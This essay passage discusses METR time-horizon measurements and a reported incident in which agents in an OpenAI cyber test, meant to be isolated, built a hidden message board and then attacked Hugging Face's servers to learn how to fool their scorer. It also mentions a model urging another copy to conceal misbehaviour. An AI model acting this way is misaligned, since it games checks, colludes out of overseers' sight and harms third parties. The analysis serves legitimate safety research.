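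In terms of suboptimal POWER, the first and last rows use different reward functions. A successful cheat achieves the goal of making the scoring program report a pass, but not the goal of solving the problem within the rules. Developers who want useful work care about the second goal, while anyone worried about what the system might do to achieve a goal should look at both.

The standard method can still understate the system's ability at the second goal, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. In that case, the honest policy was in its repertoire but *pol* didn't return it. Leaving out the cheating runs doesn't solve this, because METR then has no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

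### Longer tasks and real work

METR's suite has few tasks hard enough for the newest systems. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Estimates were already imprecise by then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR more often has to guess how long the very long ones would take people.

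METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

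The models did worse at tasks that require judgement. When they designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Results from real workplaces are lower too. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI systems can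 do in real research.

Part of this gap comes from the kind of task. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. A computer can mark all of the original tasks, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Another part may come from the human times, since an employee who knows a project does more in four hours than a newcomer. The two figures average over different goals and starting states, so neither is the system's true power. The workplace figure is the better guide for goals that resemble OpenAI's research.

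### Policies that a test can miss

A test can also make a system look weaker than it is. If the prompt is poor, the model may fail at a task it could do with better instructions. METR tries to prevent this by first running each model on a small set of practice tasks, choosing a suitable scaffold and fixing failures unrelated to the model's ability. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens. The Mendel Gödel Machine made its gains without changing the underlying model, which shows how much such choices can matter.

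A missing tool has a similar effect. A model without internet access scores zero at finding a current train time, even if it could look one up with a browser. That score is correct for the system tested, but it would mislead anyone planning to give the model internet access. Evaluators can come closer to measuring the repertoire by testing several prompts and sets of tools and keeping the best result achieved without cheating on each task, though an untested combination might do better.

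Goals that nobody tested are the hardest omission to correct. A test of one agent's programming ability doesn't measure how well it could persuade a customer or what a thousand agents could do together. Testers can add tasks, but only for possibilities they have thought of. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests did several things that the test was not meant to measure.

### Agents that acted on real systems

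The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of cyber skills in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them nevertheless set up a shared message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers.

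Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of a mistake in the test. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained improperly, so they began to look for ways to fool it.

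The investigators concluded that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, and a lesser one was to steal the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected the research to be useful to everyone on the board and were generally inclined to help one another.

The investigators understand that OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents feared, so the flags alone would have earned a pass. The agents could already execute a policy that achieved their goal, but a false belief about the check stopped them from selecting it, and they attacked a real company to find out about the check.

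OpenAI reported, in a presentation that Wijk and colleagues cite, that agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues' investigation covered neither. Before the attack, OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to make another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

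### Ability and tendency

The attack is strong evidence of ability, since one success proves that a group of agents in that position could break into a well-known company's servers. No ExploitGym score would have recorded this. But the ability belongs to the group, and Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar skill probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn.

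The success also depended on circumstances, since one agent found working login details for Hugging Face that someone had left exposed on the internet. In Morriss's terms from the third section, the attack demonstrates ableness in that situation, but it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against other companies. Despite their access to the servers, the agents had not achieved their own goal by 13 July, because they had found no general way to fool the scorer.

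It is harder to determine whether the agents tend to seek power. Access to another company's computers and data would help with many goals, so breaking in probably counts as seeking suboptimal POWER under Turner and colleagues' definition. But a tendency depends on how often an agent makes such choices across different goals, and nearly all of these agents had the same goal. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. They were reading one another's messages, so their behavior is closer to one observation of a group than to 533 separate observations.

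The timing is weak evidence for the investigators' account of the motive. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply after it failed to produce useful clues about the scorer, whereas agents that wanted access for its own sake would have had reason to continue. The evidence is weak because many runs, including those of all the attack's main coordinators, ended at about the same time for reasons the investigators don't know.

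An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by giving agents a range of goals and an opportunity to gain access that helps with only some of them. If the agents gain access only when it helps, giving them solvable tasks and correcting their beliefs about the scorer might prevent a similar attack. If they gain access regardless, those changes wouldn't be enough. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run such an experiment on the main model involved because they couldn't query it. They also didn't investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to address both questions.

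Ordinary capability tests don't fill this gap. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five tasks to judge how far the model might speed up AI research. It did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its aims and behaviour are what its developers intend. A system's scores on these tasks, whether high or low, don't show whether it would take more access than it needs.

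METR did consider the model's tendencies in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open cheating and concealment somewhat reassuring, reasoning that a company able to detect these would probably also detect systematic power-seeking. OpenAI's later disclosure about message boards weakens that argument if the company hadn't noticed the boards by June. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Investigators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to distinguish hidden misbehavior from a real improvement.
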